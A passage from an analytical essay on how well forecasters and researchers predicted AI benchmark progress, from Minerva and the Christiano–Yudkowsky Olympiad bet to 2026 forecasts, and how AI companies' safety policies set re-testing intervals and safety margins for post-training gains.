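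Much of the task was spotting bad runs, since only 38% of those 370 scored above 55%. The predictor also has to be refitted for each base model. With 400 runs on a Llama model, 73% of its predictions were within 3 points, and with 450 runs on a smaller Qwen model, 75% were. All the runs used the same kind of fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters, and Luo and colleagues don't claim that the predictor works for other kinds.

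An untried fine-tuning method has no past runs to learn from. The base model's pass@k can still serve as a rough ceiling on the fine-tuned model's performance, but it is least reliable for methods that add new skills, which are the methods that matter most.

The most practical alternative is to run a small pilot. But a pilot can fail either because the method is bad or because the model is too small, as DeepSeek's first attempts at reinforcement learning and Google's instruction tuning of small models showed.

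For reinforcement learning, counting the groups that contain a correct answer could help distinguish these explanations. If a pilot had only three such groups, its failure is weak evidence against the method. If it had several hundred and still didn't improve, the recipe is more likely to be the problem. Researchers would first need to establish the right threshold for full-sized language models.

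A proper test of forecasts for untried methods would give forecasters a description of a new method and only the results available before its first large run. The forecasters would record the gain they expected and the skills it would affect, and someone would later compare their answers with the outcome. None of these experiments did this, and in most the results to be predicted already existed.

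## What forecasters expected and how safety policies allow for jumps

Forecasting contests meet part of that standard, because participants record their forecasts before the results exist. They also have to allow for new methods they haven't heard of. In most contests since 2021, participants have underestimated progress in AI, especially in mathematics.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at UC Berkeley opened a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind, who earn money for accurate probabilities, estimated the best score any AI system would reach by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of 12,000 competition problems for school students, on which the record at the time was 6.9%.

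Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be 12.7% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva model reached 50.3%. The forecasters had not expected scores above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly optimistic. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, they expected 57.1% and the record reached about 68%. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on a test of understanding videos, but slower on recognizing images altered to fool the model.

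Hypermind's software limited how wide some of the forecast distributions could be, but this explains little of the error on MATH. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought it 90% likely that the result would have exceeded his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt paid a forecasting group called Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast, made with software that had no such limit. The group put 50.3%, the score reached in 2022, at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

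Google published Minerva's result on June 30, the day the question closed. Until then, the published record was 6.9%. If Google had waited until July, the forecast of 12.7% would have been 5.8 points too high instead of 37.6 points too low.

Forecasters would have done better with wider distributions. One commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. A forecaster who had looked up several such cases would have assigned a higher probability to a large rise on MATH, even without knowing what would cause it.

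### Where Minerva's score came from

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) made Minerva by continuing the next-token training of three existing PaLM models, without changing their architecture or size. They trained mostly on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, and cleaned the web pages in a way that kept the formulas, which ordinary text processing often removes. The largest model, with 540 billion parameters, trained on another 26 billion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOPs by the usual rule of thumb.

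When answering, Minerva could also write many solutions to the same problem and choose the most common final answer. These are the results for the largest model:

| Test | PaLM | After technical training | With voting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |
| University science problems | 7.1% | 17.6% | 30.8% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 56.5% | 58.8% | 78.5% |
| Science and mathematics part of MMLU | 58.7% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

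On MATH, the technical training added 24.8 points and voting over 64 answers added 16.7. On GSM8K, the training added only 2.3 points, while voting added almost 20. Voting on GSM8K didn't depend on the technical training, since earlier research had already reached 74.4% by using voting with plain PaLM.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of prompting. Both models received the same four solved examples before each MATH problem, so the 8.8% already includes whatever the examples contributed. PaLM's score on GSM8K also depended heavily on the worked solutions in its prompt. On the MMLU questions, the last column combines voting with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, so that gain can't be attributed to voting alone.

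With only a good prompt, PaLM scored 8.8%, below the 12.7% that forecasters expected, so the extra training and the voting explain the whole overshoot. However, PaLM may not be the best guide to what general-purpose models could do. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public model, which scored 19.1% on MATH with one answer per problem.

The technical training raised MATH scores far more than model size did. Minerva with 8 billion parameters scored 14.1%, beating a PaLM model about 67 times larger. This matches the compute-equivalent gain of more than 67 that Davidson and colleagues gave for hard mathematics. Training on the benchmark's own training problems was much less effective, raising the 8-billion-parameter PaLM from 1.5% to 5.6% and not helping Minerva at all.

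Voting selected only some of the correct answers the models could produce. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva solved 27.6% of MATH problems with one answer and 43.4% with voting, but at least one of 256 answers was correct for 84.5% of the problems. Some of those correct answers came from faulty reasoning. After correcting for this, Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the model had found a valid solution to more than 68% of the problems.

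Someone could have foreseen the direction of these gains in 2021, because training on program code had already produced much better programming models. Their size was harder to guess from published results, but a pilot training run would have shown much of it. The smallest Minerva model took two weeks to train and scored more than nine times as high as the PaLM model it started from. Forecasters had no such pilot, and the research on voting that Google relied on came out only after the contest closed.

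Most of the forecasters' 11-point error on MMLU corresponds to a better division of compute between model size and data. The record score was close to that of Chinchilla, which had used this better division to beat Gopher by 7.6 points with the same compute.

### Better forecasts in the second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt forecast results on MATH and MMLU for June 2023. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast, so progress was slightly slower than the median prediction. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) judged that the public forecasting site Metaculus had done slightly better.

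Steinhardt had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and estimated how much each could add. He had expected gains from a larger model and from better step-by-step reasoning, but had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data. The new MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on mathematical text and step-by-step solutions. GPT-4 also set the MMLU record, mostly through scale.

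The methods that caused the surprise of 2022 were now public, so a forecaster could estimate what they would do with a better base model. Hypermind's forecasters still got MMLU wrong. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining the strengths of Minerva and Chinchilla would already have given 74.2%.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, have long disagreed about how suddenly AI will improve. Christiano expects mostly gradual progress, at least where many people are working on a problem, because a weaker version of an invention usually comes before the impressive one. Yudkowsky thinks a single insight can cause a sudden jump that you couldn't predict from earlier trends. In 2021, they argued over whether AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, had been such a jump. Christiano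 thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating its size.

Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted a prediction that would separate their views within a few years. They settled on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, could win gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) puts Christiano's probability below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests, and considered a bronze or silver medal much more likely than gold.

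In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. Each solved five of the six problems but failed to solve the last and hardest one. Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

A simple way to score the two forecasts is to compare the probabilities they gave to what happened. Yudkowsky's was twice as high, which is worth one bit of evidence:

log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1

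If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained much less:

log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13

Someone who had considered both forecasters equally credible would therefore move to 67% for Yudkowsky and 33% for Christiano. Someone who had started at 90% for Christiano would still favor him, at about 82%. Neither forecaster deserves much credit for the result, since both had called the event unlikely.

The result is even weaker evidence about their general theories. Christiano pointed out in advance that theorem proving had received little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate, so the result couldn't really test whether progress is gradual in crowded fields. His 8% was mostly an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Much of the discussion below the post was about specialized programs for geometry and formal proofs, while the models that succeeded in 2025 were language models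 writing proofs in ordinary English. A forecast can be too low because the forecaster misjudged the available methods, even if the forecaster's view of how progress generally happens is right.

Christiano treated the bet as informative about AI itself. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming capability in a short time, from 30% to perhaps 50%. Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely under Christiano's view, such as the world economy doubling within four years before any AI catastrophe, but bets on these would take far too long to settle. A larger set of short-term bets would provide better evidence, but they couldn't find one.

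### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general forecasting questions. They made forecasts between June and October, then discussed their disagreements and could revise their numbers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

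These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' estimate for the Olympiad was almost the same as Christiano's. Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress, but the superforecasters were further off on every question.

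Google published Minerva in June, while the tournament was under way. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, less than five points above Minerva's score. Steinhardt thinks they missed the result, perhaps because they ran short of time. The experts may have done better partly because they had heard about it. Forecasters who don't follow the field closely can therefore fail to account for a new method even after it is published.

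The forecasters expected too much progress on capturing carbon dioxide from the air and on cheap hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the algorithm's success partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. That success doesn't imply that the algorithm would have predicted Minerva, which broke the trend.

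### Forecasts after reasoning models

Forecasters did much better in a survey on progress during 2025. The 421 participants, mostly people early in careers related to AI, answered around the start of that year, shortly after OpenAI had announced the results of o3, its successor to o1. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

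| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |

The forecasters were close on the first two benchmarks and too optimistic on software repair. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they weren't typical of the public or even of AI researchers. But those who expected this sooner were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

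Forecasts for 2026 were again too low. In August 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd estimated that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026. It was already 40% at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it had reached 94%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a similar miss on a programming benchmark, where the forecast for the end of 2026 was 23% but the actual score was already 53% at the end of 2025. Most other forecasters on the same panel had expected less progress than Todd.

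Todd did better on the stricter version of METR's time horizon, which requires a model to complete 80% of tasks of a given length. Most of the panel expected this horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd's forecast of six hours seemed on track in October.

Forecasters were further off on unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because finding new ideas had seemed quite different from solving hard problems with known answers.

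#### New methods or a faster trend?

Todd gives two main reasons for the low benchmark forecasts. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster trend that began with reasoning models would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also thought in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

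FrontierMath shows how much the second mistake can matter. The odds of success are the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. The best score before o3 was 2%, or odds of 0.02, and by the end of 2025 it was 40.7%, or odds of 0.69. The odds grew about 34-fold in a year. At that rate, the score would have reached about 91% in September 2026, close to the actual 94%.

This calculation makes the result look easier to predict than it was. Before 2025 began, OpenAI had already announced that o3 scored 24%. Starting from that score, the odds only doubled during 2025, and the same method would have predicted about 55% for September. The right starting point depends on whether o3 was an unusual step or part of the new trend, and a forecaster at the end of 2025 had to judge that from very few data points.

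New methods therefore explain most of the forecasting error on MATH in 2022. Forecasters' errors on benchmarks in 2026 seem to come more from doubting that a known method would keep improving so fast. The two causes are hard to separate after 2024 because developers improved reinforcement learning while also using much more compute for it, and nobody has trained the 2026 models with 2024 methods to measure the difference.

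### Re-testing and safety margins

The same uncertainty affects companies that test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A test shows what a model can do with the prompts, tools and post-training it had at the time. If someone later finds a better way to use or train the same model, it may become dangerous without any new pre-training. The companies' first safety policies dealt with this by requiring new tests at set intervals, usually measured in "effective compute", which is compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

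| Original rule | Growth in effective compute | Other reason to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | Every 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | A major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six. All three companies have revised their policies since, so the table describes how they first approached the problem, not their current obligations.

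Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic also aimed to design tests with a safety margin, so that a model would trigger them at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. This sixfold margin was larger than the fourfold testing interval so that a model couldn't pass through it between two tests.

Suppose a model fails the test at 1 unit of effective compute and becomes dangerous at 6. A model at 0.9 units passes. If its effective compute then grows fourfold, it fails the next test at 3.6 units, before it becomes dangerous. But if the company adopts a post-training method that multiplies effective compute by 10, which is Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning models, the model reaches 9 units in one step. The margin would be too small unless the company tested the model again before using it, or had already tried a similar method during the first test.

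Testing at a fixed interval of months is also unreliable, since DeepSeek released R1 less than a month after V3. A company can solve this problem for its own releases by testing every new version before anyone uses it. That doesn't help once the company has published a model's parameters or someone has stolen them, because other people can then post-train the model and the company can't take the copies back.

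Effective compute is a poor unit for a safety margin. On hard mathematics, Minerva's training had the same effect as using at least 67 times as much compute, but it added almost nothing to the largest model's score on school mathematics. A company that used the average gain across many tests could badly underestimate the gain in the ability it was worried about. Setting the margin as a score on the relevant test would avoid converting gains into effective compute, but the company would still have to guess how much a future method could add to that score.

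Forecasts haven't helped much with this either. In the survey on 2025, forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that models could meaningfully help people with little training.

#### Current policies

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a substantially different version (Anthropic, 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organized around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, and risk reports that outside experts can review. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term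 Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers.

External review can reveal weak tests or careless assumptions about later gains. But reviewers have the same difficulty as forecasters when a method is new, and a risk report can become outdated as quickly as a test result.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses both approaches. Companies that sign it agree to run lighter tests at points during a model's life that they can define by time, training compute, stage of development or the amount of compute used to answer. They also agree to include safety margins when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and one stated reason is that models may improve after the assessment. The code doesn't specify the size of the margins, so a company can adapt them to the ability in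 question but can also make them too small.

To choose a number, a company would need to know how quickly post-training gains accumulate. Researchers working with SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, tried to estimate this by extending the survey by Davidson and colleagues. They converted the gains from tools, fine-tuning and other techniques into equivalent increases in compute and looked for a trend over time. Their very rough estimates relied on a lot of guesswork, and they concluded that the existing data were insufficient for a good forecast.

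They recommended testing how well different techniques combine, because the gains may overlap, as they did for transformer components, or one technique may make another work better. They also recommended measuring gains directly on tests of dangerous abilities, because an average over ordinary tasks may be a poor measure of those abilities.
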